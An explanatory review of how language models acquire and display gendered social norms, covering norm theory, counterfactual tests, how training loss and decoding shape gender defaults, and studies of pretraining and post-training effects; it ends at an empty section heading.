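# Gendered Social Norms in Language Models and the Counterfactual Tests That Detect Them

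## What a gendered social norm is, and what it means for a model to have one

Gendered social norms are a society's informal rules about what women and men should do, such as who wears a dress, who proposes marriage, and who stays home with a sick child. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text written by people who lived under such rules, and the models reproduce some of the rules in what they write.

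A language model given the story opening "Daniel wore a skirt to his sister's wedding. When he walked in, the guests" could continue with "stared" or with "stood up to greet him". Suppose it has the guests stare at Daniel but greet a woman in the same skirt. The model has then learned something from its training text about gender and clothing. This could be a norm about who may wear what, or only that men rarely wear skirts.

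A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to wordings, and it learned to do so by predicting the next piece of a text, or in some designs a missing piece. After "the guests", it gives every word it knows a probability, say 0.20 for "stared" and 0.05 for "smiled". (Strictly these are tokens, which can be fragments of words.) The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

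P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This lets a researcher compare two wordings of a sentence even if the model would never have written either.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run a large amount of human text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. Post-training then uses instructions, example answers and ratings to shape how the model answers people. A model that has only been pretrained continues Daniel's story roughly the way similar stories in that text went. After post-training, it might do the same or add that anyone can wear a skirt.

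### A fact, a stereotype, a norm and a default

Most nurses are women, which is a statistical fact. A gender stereotype is a belief about what women or men are like or usually do. Borgida, Hunt and Kim (2005), in *On the Use of Gender Stereotyping Research in Sex Discrimination Litigation*, report a consistent finding that people see men as "agentic" (assertive and achievement-oriented) and women as communal, nurturing and passive. A gendered social norm is a shared rule about what women or men should do, which a group upholds through approval and disapproval. The word "norm" is also used more loosely for a group's average behaviour, as Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cultural Compass*, but average behaviour is a statistical fact.

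A default expectation is what a model assumes about gender when the text does not settle the matter. It can be measured directly by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "she" and "he" after "The nurse picked up the chart, and then". Human readers have defaults too. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) draw on the linguist Stephen Levinson's idea that people give a plain expression its most typical reading, so speakers add a word mainly when the case is not typical. In their example, one photo caption calls a white girl "a little girl", while another calls an Asian girl "an Asian girl". Similarly, speakers say "male nurse" because people typically assume a nurse is a woman.

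*EuroGEST* (2025), a study of models across European languages, measures such defaults. It compares the probabilities a model gives to a masculine and a feminine wording of the same sentence and scales the ratio from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a masculine lean. Since a model may lean masculine on everything, its score has to be compared with its general masculine rate in that language. If that rate is 0.6 and the model scores 0.45 on sentences about being neat (a stereotype of women), the stereotype has lowered the score by 0.15, although 0.45 on its own looks close to neutral. In every language, all the models in the study scored lower on average for feminine stereotypes than for masculine ones.

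A default can come from any of the other three. "She" after "nurse" could reflect the make-up of the profession, a belief that women are caring, or disapproval of men who do such work, and the probability could be the same in each case. Words other than job titles can also set off a default. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes that research on gender bias in models has dealt almost exclusively with labels such as occupations and pronouns, and hardly at all with the vocabulary of physical description.

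### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines social norms by what people expect of one another. On her account a norm rests on:

- empirical expectations: people believe that a large enough part of their group conforms;
- normative expectations: people believe that a large enough part of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may punish or reward them;
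- a conditional preference: they prefer to conform provided they hold both expectations.

Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they can differ from what a person privately thinks is right. Daniel's cousin may see nothing wrong with wearing a skirt and still wear trousers, because he thinks the other men will wear them and expects the guests to hold it against him if he doesn't. Bicchieri predicts that when the two conflict, people will follow the expectation over their private view.

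A convention needs only the empirical expectation and the preference. Someone who bows where everyone else shakes hands looks odd, but nobody else is worse off. Breaking a social norm also makes others worse off, which gives them a reason to punish it.

Bicchieri's main gendered example is honour killing, in which relatives kill a woman because their community believes that her conduct has shamed the family. She models it as a game between one family and the rest of the community. Each family does best if everyone abandons the honour code, second best if everyone follows it, and worst if it alone refuses, because its neighbours ridicule and shun it. Universal obedience and universal abandonment are therefore both stable, so a norm can last even though everyone would be better off without it.

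A gendered social norm can last even if most people dislike it. Each person sees the others comply, mistakes their compliance for approval and keeps quiet. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Text is mostly public behaviour, so a model that learns from it could pick up a rule that many of the writers privately rejected.

### Describing women and men, and prescribing to them

Psychologists separately arrived at a similar distinction. *Who Women Are, Who Women Should Be* (Burgess and Borgida, 1999) distinguishes descriptive stereotypes, about what women are like, from prescriptive stereotypes, about what they should be like. Heilman observes in *Description and Prescription* that the two overlap a great deal in content, so people often demand of women the traits they think are typical of women. Prentice and Carranza (2002) also studied prohibitions, which concern traits that a man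 or a woman should not show. Bosson et al. (2022) call these shoulds and should-nots "gender rules" and draw on precarious manhood theory, which holds that the rules are stricter for boys and men. If that is right, a man in a skirt breaks a stricter rule than a woman in trousers.

Experiments can distinguish descriptive stereotypes from prescriptive ones. Borgida and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Madeline Heilman and others asked participants to judge employees in a managerial job. With no information about past performance, participants inferred that the man was more competent than the woman. When they read that senior management had rated her extremely competent, that gap closed, but they liked her less than the equally successful man and thought she was more hostile. The dislike was weaker when the job was stereotypically female or neutral. The competence gap looks like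 the effect of a descriptive stereotype that filled in for missing information, since it closed when participants learned more. Learning of the woman's success triggered the dislike, which looks like a penalty for breaking a rule.

One person alone can hold a prescriptive stereotype, such as the belief that women should be modest. The stereotype becomes a social norm in Bicchieri's sense when people believe that others hold it too and behave accordingly.

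### Hard cases

Suppose that nine nurses in ten are women and a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 when referring to a nurse. This default is accurate and does not yet involve a norm. But if the program always picks the most likely word, every nurse in its stories will be a woman. The match may also be luck, because groups are not mentioned in text in proportion to their numbers. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted how often racial labels were attached to "person", "woman" and "man" in a 20-billion-word collection of news, and compared the counts with US census figures. The rank order agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but the amounts did not (0.21, which could easily be chance).

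An office handbook might tell women to wear skirts, though nobody has enforced the rule for years. If women there neither follow it nor think that colleagues expect them to, the rule exists only on paper. If they follow it only to match the others, it is a convention, and Bicchieri includes dress codes among her examples of conventions. But the rule could still be a social norm without visible enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a version of her definition in which the threat of punishment is optional, since people may comply because they accept that others are entitled to expect it. Punishment can also be hard to see. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point to silence, avoidance and exclusion as common sanctions, and the offender can't tell from these which rule she broke. Better evidence of a norm is what colleagues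 would think of a woman who came in trousers, and what she expects them to think.

Men usually propose marriage to women, and this regularity can have different explanations. It is a convention if couples follow it only because they need to know which of them will ask. It is a norm if a woman holds back because she expects people to think less of her for asking first, and would ask if she stopped expecting that. A man who would propose regardless of what others did or thought is following a habit or a personal value. Different couples in the same town could have different reasons, and counting who proposes would not distinguish them.

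The last case is a model that can state a norm without applying it. When asked whether guests at a traditional wedding would disapprove of a man in a skirt, it answers yes, but when it writes the scene, the guests don't react. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Real Men are Tough* (Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models endorse masculinity norms less when asked but show a stronger male-directed bias under uncertainty. Researchers who study norms in people already make similar distinctions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists representing a norm, following it and enforcing it as different objects of study.

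### Applying a norm without having beliefs

Bicchieri defines a norm in terms of beliefs and preferences, and the ability to predict words does not guarantee that a model has either. Her definition can still guide a test of behaviour. A model applies a gendered norm if it writes differently about people who follow a rule and people who break it, and that difference depends on their gender. For example, it might write that the guests stare at Daniel in his skirt, advise him to change clothes, or include a plot reason for his skirt but not for a woman's.

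The difference should also depend on whether people disapprove, rather than on how rare the behavior is. Suppose one version of the story says that men hardly ever wear skirts but nobody minds, and another says that many men wear them and the older guests disapprove. A model that follows the norm will describe stares in the second version, while one that follows frequency alone will describe them in the first. Stares in both would suggest a fixed association between men, skirts and staring that doesn't change with the description of the guests.

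Imitation is not enough for a model to have a norm, because its output can match a group's conduct without separating what the group enforces from what it happens to do. Wynn and colleagues showed this by putting a small "newcomer" model into a debate with two other models, which shared their reasoning only with participants who followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer had only a record of earlier debates to learn from and largely failed to follow such rules, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. An added component for working out the rule helped. But when the other participants also had pointless habits, the newcomer copied those along with the rule, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised this. The experiment is weak evidence about how well models know gender norms, because its rules were chosen to be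 absent from the training text, whereas gender norms are common in that text.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish norms between people, which a model should recognise, from norms for the conversation between a person and an AI. Rules about dress, housework and marriage are norms between people, so a model "applies" them when it describes, predicts, judges or advises in line with them. That is not always a fault, since a novelist who asks for a scene at a village wedding in 1950 probably wants the guests to stare at someone who breaks those rules.

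### Two kinds of harm

Researchers distinguish between representational and allocative harm to a group. A system does representational harm when it portrays people in a demeaning or stereotyped way or leaves them out, as with the missing male nurses. It does allocative harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans and job interviews, unequally. A story about Daniel can directly do only representational harm, while a model that ranks his job application can do allocative harm. Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. Borgida and colleagues cite research in which people judged unlikable employees less worthy of raises and promotions, so a reference letter that makes a successful woman sound cold may cost her money.

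### One sentence, altered in three ways

A counterfactual test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. A researcher can alter the sentence about Daniel in three ways and ask the model each time how the guests reacted.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Daniel wore a skirt to his sister's wedding. |
| Person swap | Danielle wore a skirt to her sister's wedding. |
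| Text-wide swap | Danielle wore a skirt to her brother's wedding. |
| Altered-norm test | In a country where men wear skirts and women wear trousers, Daniel wore a skirt to his sister's wedding. |

The person swap changes the gender of only one person. The text-wide swap exchanges all the gendered words in a story or corpus, so "sister" becomes "brother", and whoever runs it has to decide whether "skirt" counts as gendered.

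If the guests stare at Daniel and not at Danielle, gender has probably affected the output. Whether that difference is unfair is a separate question. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision about a person would be the same had the person's gender been different, so it applies to decisions rather than to scenes like this wedding. The altered-norm test keeps Daniel as he was and changes the society around him. A model that can reason within that society should write guests who don't remark on Daniel but stare at Danielle if she then arrives in a skirt.

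## How training text becomes a gendered expectation

A language model learns to associate carpenters with men by predicting text, without any developer writing that rule. If most sentences about carpenters continue with "he", the model predicts them better by giving "he" a high probability after "carpenter", and pretraining keeps adjusting the model towards better predictions.

### Learning the share of "he" and "she"

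Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that open with "The carpenter put down the saw, and then". Of these, 850 continue with "he" and 150 with "she". Let p be the probability that the model gives to "he", which leaves 1 − p for "she". For every sentence, the training program computes a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The average loss over the 1,000 sentences is

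L(p) = −0.85 ln p − 0.15 ln(1 − p)

An even guess (p = 0.5) has a loss of 0.693. The loss is lowest, 0.423, at p = 0.85. At p = 0.99 it rises to 0.699, slightly worse than the even guess, because each of the 150 "she" sentences has a loss of 4.6. The minimum always falls at the pronoun's share in the text.

Training moves p, the model's probability of "he", to 0.85 in small steps. Each "he" sentence raises the model's score for "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each "she" sentence lowers it by an amount proportional to p. At p = 0.5 the two changes are the same size, so p rises because there are more "he" sentences. As p rises, each "he" sentence raises the score less and each "she" sentence lowers it more. With 85% "he" sentences and 15% "she" sentences, the changes balance when 0.85 × (1 − p) = 0.15 × p, which gives p = 0.85.

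Few real sentences start with the same words, so the model has to combine what it learned from different ones. It represents words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A model that has rarely seen a pronoun after "joiner" can still give "he" a higher probability than "she", because "joiner" resembles "carpenter". The model also uses the rest of the sentence, so after "The carpenter, a mother of two, put down the saw, and then", it should give nearly all the probability to "she". The figure of 0.85 is an average over sentences that don't otherwise indicate the person's gender.

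Norms can enter the model in the same way. Suppose someone stares in 400 of 1,000 scenes where a man arrives in a skirt, and in 20 of 1,000 scenes where a woman does. A model that predicts these scenes well will give a stare a probability of about 0.40 for the man and 0.02 for the woman. The loss is the same whether people stare out of disapproval or surprise, so the model can learn that difference only from other words in the scene.

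### Exaggeration when the program picks a word

A model with p = 0.85 has learned the pattern in the text accurately. The output also depends on decoding, the procedure by which the program picks a word from the probabilities. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 850 of 1,000 stories will have a male carpenter. If it always picks the most likely word (greedy decoding), all 1,000 will, even though the model is the same.

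There are settings in between. The most common one is temperature, a number T that sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1:

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p = 0.85, the share of "he" is 85% at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.7, 97% at 0.5 and above 99.9% at 0.2. Other settings discard unlikely words before the model picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Here, a total of 0.9 would keep both pronouns, while a total of 0.8 would remove "she".

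Lower temperatures exaggerate a model's existing gender lean, whether towards men or women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 jobs, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the workers were women more often than US employment figures would suggest. Each drop of about 0.3 in temperature multiplied the odds that a worker was a woman by roughly 1.4, as one would expect if the models already leaned towards women in most of these jobs.

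### Why text differs from the world

A model that exactly matched the gender shares in its training text would still not match those in the workforce. People tend to mention what is unusual, so "male" may appear next to "nurse" more often than "female" does, and a simple count of neighbouring words could make nursing look like a man's job. Pronouns are less affected, because English writers usually need one whether the nurse is a man or a woman.

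Selective mention probably distorts what a model learns about norms more than what it learns about jobs. A novelist who puts a man in a skirt usually wants it to matter to the story, whereas a man who wore one to a real wedding without incident may never be written about. Men in skirts would then draw stares more often in text than at real weddings, and a model that learned the rate in text would overestimate how much people disapprove.

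Who writes, and about whom, is also uneven. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and found that men outnumbered women among the authors, though the gap narrowed in recent decades. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research that Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) cite in *How Far Can Bias Go?*

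Thaler and colleagues studied 220 occupations in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

They also scored how far each occupation was from an even split. With two genders, the score is the distance between the female share and one half, so a 75–25 split scores 0.25 in either direction. The average was 0.25. Construction scored 0.37, healthcare support 0.01 and cleaning 0.02. Women do most of the care work in the United States, so a nearly even split in the text underrepresents them. The general surplus of male words has offset the stereotype that care work is women's work.

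These counts don't show whether a gendered word refers to the carpenter. "The carpenter showed her the table" adds a female word to the carpenter's total even if "her" refers to a customer. A language model uses word order and grammar, so it can learn which words refer to the carpenter, and its default gender for a carpenter may not match the counts.

### Word embeddings in 2016 and 2017

The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, based on the words around it in a large collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer" and adding the one for "woman" led to "homemaker", and they named their paper *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* after this analogy.

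Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases*, replaced single analogies with a statistical test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. The embedding test uses the cosine between two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, the association is

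s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Two further sets X and Y are then compared through an effect size:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

One test compared how closely men's and women's names were associated with career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding". A name's association is its average cosine with the career words minus its average cosine with the family words, so if "John" averages 0.30 and 0.20, its association is 0.10. The effect size was 1.81 out of a maximum of 2, meaning that men's names were associated with career words over family words much more strongly than women's names were. In a related test, the gender association of 50 job titles had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States.

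This was strong evidence that ordinary text carries information about who does which work, and that a program can extract it from word patterns alone. It was weaker evidence about what anyone believes or enforces, because an association, like a default, doesn't reveal whether a fact, a stereotype or a norm lies behind it. Words can also appear near each other without one describing the other. Madhusudan and colleagues give the example "the woman visited her doctor", in which the doctor is someone else. When they computed embeddings from novels of the 1950s, "nurse" was closer to the female words than to the male ones whether they counted neighbours within 5, 10 or 15 words. Whether it was closer to the male or the non-binary words depended on the distance they used.

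*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) used the same method to measure the gender associations of about 100,000 words and phrases in 12 models, from older embeddings to recent generative models. In all 12, more abstract terms tended to have more male associations. The average correlation was only 0.17 in size, so abstractness is a poor predictor of any one word's gender association, but the result shows that gendered patterns extend far beyond job titles.

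### From the data to the output

To test whether a generative model reproduces such counts, Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B, a 2024 model trained on it. They gave the pretrained model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", and generated 50 continuations for every combination of occupation, opening and decoding setting. Occupations with more women in the text also had more women in the output, but the average distance from an even split rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.35 in the output, equivalent to a 75–25 split becoming 85–15.

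Decoding doesn't explain this rise, which appeared under all four settings tested. One was plain random drawing at a temperature of 1, which should leave the learned shares as they are. The others were a temperature of 0.7, top-k with 40 words and top-p with a total of 0.9. Together, the decoding setting and the type of opening explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the output was female. A small effect is consistent with the carpenter example, where top-k and top-p would keep both pronouns and a temperature of 0.7 would only move 85% to 92%. Thaler and colleagues didn't test greedy decoding, which should exaggerate the learned shares the most.

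Part of the rise may come from a difference in counting. The Dolma figure is a count of gendered words, but the output figure is a count of whole texts, excluding any that contained both male and female words. A story about a carpenter and his wife would add female words to the first count but be left out of the second. The openings may also contribute, since asking for a "typical" day encourages the model to describe a typical carpenter. I therefore consider the match between data and output better established than the amount of amplification.

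Later work suggests the relationship is less simple. Gadhia and colleagues found that the pretrained version of OLMo 3 portrayed a higher share of workers as women than US employment statistics do for nearly all of 84 occupations, whereas the older OLMo under-represented women. The two studies used different prompts and ways of identifying gender, so the reversal may not be entirely due to the newer model or its text. The jobs still followed a familiar order, with carpenters the least likely of the 15 occupations to be women and secretaries the most likely across all versions of OLMo 3.

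Gadhia and colleagues also checked whether word counts could explain the model's change after further training on about 2.1 million example answers. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones in these examples, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. The odds of a female worker still more than doubled, whereas copying the gender shares for each job would have lowered them.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed timeline, based on saved copies of models from different points in training. It uses two benchmarks of sentence pairs, where one version fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining, while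 the model was also learning general language skills.

They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most in the pairs where the training text did. For this they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

At the start of training, these word associations did not correlate positively with the models' preferences. By step 2,000 they did in both models tested, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes along with the rest of the language. But models learn most of what they know about words in the same period, so the timing alone can't show that co-occurrence is the cause. The benchmarks also cover race, religion and other categories besides gender.

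### Changing the text

A stronger test of cause is to alter the text and train again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*, using a family of models whose exact training order they had recorded. They took a saved copy of each model and repeated the last 7% of pretraining with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They tested four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

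They tested the models on WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model matches to a person in a given job. The models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. On one of the sentence-pair benchmarks that Yahia and colleagues later used, the gender score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models. General language performance barely changed.

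Each altered run started from the same point as the original and used the same text apart from the pronouns, so the pronouns are the only plausible cause of the difference. What the models learned from them is less clear. The replacement only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, so "he" became scarce for everyone, and some of the drop could reflect a general shift towards "she". But on a test with equal numbers of male- and female-typed jobs, a general shift should move the score only to about the halfway mark, and the largest model went past it. The experiment also doesn't show how a model would respond if the pronouns changed only in text about carpenters.

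Madhusudan and colleagues changed the text by decade. They took three existing models (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or 2024) and gave each one further training on bestsellers from a single decade, with 64 to 97 novels per decade. They then asked for completions of sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times for each version, and had GPT-4 classify the answers. For Llama 3, the results were:

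| Decade of the novels | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% |

Most of the remaining answers gave no clear gender. The rise from 8% to 22% is weak evidence because it reflects only 4 answers versus 11. Grouping the decades gives larger samples. The CEO was a woman in 12 of 200 answers (6%) from the versions trained on novels from before 1990, and in 23 of 150 (15%) from the later ones. After this training, the three models also gave similar answers. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of their answers, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as evidence that the results depend more on the books than on the choice of model.

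It is harder to say how the books changed the model's answers. The 1950s novels don't contain the term "CEO", so the model can't have learned the gender of CEOs from pronouns near that word. It may have generalised from the bosses, owners and wives in those novels, or the old-fashioned prose may have brought out what the model had already learned about the 1950s in pretraining. Many of the novels may not have been new to the models, because a large collection of books that developers have used for pretraining includes 59% of the 1950s titles and 92% of those from the 2000s. The later training caused the change in the answers, but the answers don't necessarily reflect the content of the novels directly.

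A small amount of text can change a model's associations. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, further trained older models on articles from one of five news outlets and saw changes after about 1,000 articles. After training on Fox News, one model's typical completions for women lost "interesting" and "equal" and gained "insecure" and "entitled". Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, lowered the bias scores of five small models by further training them on altered news commentary. They swapped the gendered words in the commentary and had a larger model rewrite the sentences to sound natural.

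### Training on stated facts

The patterns described so far come from many examples, but text also contains general statements, such as "most teachers in this country are men", which could teach a model something the examples don't. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested this by making the two conflict. They wrote 300 short profiles of teachers in which 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, and reversed the pattern in other runs. For a few countries, they left out the profiles and included only statements. If Italy was one of them, the profiles from France and Spain would suggest that its teachers are mostly men, while the statements could say that nearly all are women.

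They trained GPT-3 and Llama 2 models on the profiles alone (D) and on the profiles plus the statements (M), and measured how far the statements moved the odds:

effect = ln [P_M(female) / P_M(male)] − ln [P_D(female) / P_D(male)]

The sign is reversed when the statements describe men, so a positive number always means a shift in the stated direction. The effect was positive for every model. For the largest GPT-3 it was 0.52, which would raise a 20% chance of a female teacher to about 30%. The largest effect, 1.46 in a Llama 2 model, would raise the same 20% to about 52%. A model that fully followed the statements would have reached about 90%. Size made little difference within the GPT-3 family, which ranged from 0.4 to 175 billion parameters.

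The models learned something from what the statements meant and did not just link the word "female" with the name of the country, although examples had more influence. Meinke and Evans had partly guarded against word matching by including statements such as one that there are hardly any male teachers, where it would favor "male" despite the statement's meaning. They also asked about capital cities after training on statements about countries, and removed the words "male" and "female" from the statements. The effects shrank but mostly remained.

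This matters for norms because people often state them explicitly, in etiquette guides, sermons and advice columns. A model could learn from these statements even if other texts describe people behaving differently. But Meinke and Evans tested statements about what teachers are, and statements about what women should do might have a different effect.

### Text is only one of the causes

Training text alone doesn't determine a model's gendered defaults, because models trained on the same text can differ. *Seq vs Seq*, a 2025 paper, compares pairs of models trained on the same open data. Each pair has an encoder, which fills in missing words, and a decoder, which predicts the next word. Both kinds favoured male pronouns, but the encoders were much more likely to choose a neutral one, and larger decoders used male pronouns less often than smaller ones. Choenni and colleagues likewise found little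 or no correlation between the emotions that smaller and larger versions of a model associated with social groups, even though both were trained on the same data.

Chance in training also affects measured bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten training runs of one Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. The overall bias scores had standard deviations of only about 1 percentage point, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points between runs.

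That helps in judging another of their comparisons, which covered models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score on one benchmark by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Since they compared one run per mixture, I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences. Removing a whole source also changes the mix of topics, styles and authors, so even a real effect of leaving out Reddit wouldn't show that its pronouns were responsible.

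### What rests on intervention and what on correlation

The evidence that training text shapes gendered expectations comes from experiments that changed what models were trained on. The Pythia experiment is the best evidence because it changed pronouns during pretraining and held almost everything else fixed. Training on the novels, the news articles and the statements about teachers shows that later training can also change a model's associations, though those models already had a great deal of knowledge to draw on.

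The more specific claim, that a model expects a male carpenter because of the share of "he" in sentences about carpenters, has weaker support. The mathematics of the loss predicts it, and the counts in Dolma and the word associations in Yahia and colleagues' study agree with it, but those are correlations. A direct test would train several models from scratch on text that differed only in the carpenters' pronouns, with shares of "he" such as 50%, 70% and 85%, and check whether the models' probabilities tracked those shares. The Pythia experiment changed the pronouns for everyone, not just carpenters, and only towards the end of training. The evidence that models amplify the shares in their text is also correlational, except for the amplification due to decoding, which follows from the arithmetic.

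The evidence is even weaker for norms in the strict sense. None of these experiments changed how often characters disapprove of a man in a skirt, or of a woman who proposes, while keeping the number of such men and women the same. It is reasonable to expect models to learn disapproval the way they learn pronouns, since the same loss applies to both, but this remains an inference.

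## How post-training changes the norms a model shows

Pretraining gives a model gendered defaults that roughly follow its training text. Most people use models only after post-training, which can weaken, reverse, or strengthen those defaults.

### How post-training moves a default

Post-training usually has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, the model learns to predict example answers with the same loss as in pretraining. If the examples call an unnamed carpenter "they", the probability of "he" falls. Developers also collect ratings, in which people or other models compare two answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices:

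P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters can change a default without thinking about gender. If they like stories that feel fresh, and a female carpenter feels fresher than a male one, stories about her will score slightly higher. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result under that penalty is

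new odds of "she" = old odds of "she" × e^((r(she) − r(he)) / β)

Suppose post-training triples the odds of a woman for every occupation. The share of women rises from 15% to 35% for carpenters, from 50% to 75% for authors and from 90% to 96% for nurses, but their ranking by share of women stays the same.

The old odds are still a factor in the new ones, so a model can change its answers without losing what it learned in pretraining. On prompts unlike those used in post-training, the multiplier may be close to 1, and the old default can reappear. Real training only approximates this formula, but several experiments have found the same pattern.

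### More women in the same order

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to write the opening of a story whose main character had a full name and a given occupation. They ran the request 75 times for each of 106 occupations, in separate sessions, which gave 7,950 stories per model. A program inferred the characters' gender from their names and was right in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

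Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They filled at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men did so for only 5. To measure the overall lean, Chen and colleagues averaged the difference in male share over all occupations:

deviation = (1/106) × sum of (male share in the stories − male share in the benchmark)

A value of −0.20 means that the male share was 20 percentage points too low on average. The models scored between −0.14 and −0.29 against US employment figures, and between −0.19 and −0.35 against people's ratings of how male each job seems. These averages can hide exceptions, but the lean toward women extended well beyond jobs that people associate with women, and included lawyers, who were mostly female in the models' output.

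The order of the occupations was still stereotyped. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Llama 3.2 3B, tau was 0.64 against the employment figures and 0.70 against the ratings, so the rankings agreed on about 82% and 85% of pairs. All ten models were closer to the ratings, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that models mirror perceptions more than the workforce. But the difference was often small (0.54 against 0.57 for GPT-4o), and some of it may come from the employment figures, which merge jobs that the ratings keep apart, such as "writer" and "author".

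Gadhia and colleagues followed the same change through the training of OLMo 3. Compared with the pretrained version, the odds of a female worker were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The order of the jobs stayed much the same. Part of the first increase may be due to the prompt, because the pretrained version received the opening of a text to continue, while the later versions received an instruction. The later versions shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges for their estimates overlap widely.

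*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar effect on a different measure. Instruction tuning generally raised the models' expertise scores but left demographic groups in much the same order.

### Did developers overcorrect?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women may come from overcorrection, in which training intended to reduce a bias pushes the model past its target. They point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such post-training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. The pretrained OLMo 3 already overrepresented women, which suggests that post-training isn't the only cause.

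*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring female candidates. It offers overcorrection only as a hypothesis, and notes that a clean test would need a pretrained model and a post-trained counterpart with otherwise identical training data.

Whether a model has overcorrected also depends on the benchmark. A model that portrays half of its carpenters as women exceeds women's actual share of the trade but matches an even split. Gadhia and colleagues use employment figures as a reference point and say that models need not match them.

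### Asymmetries that favour women

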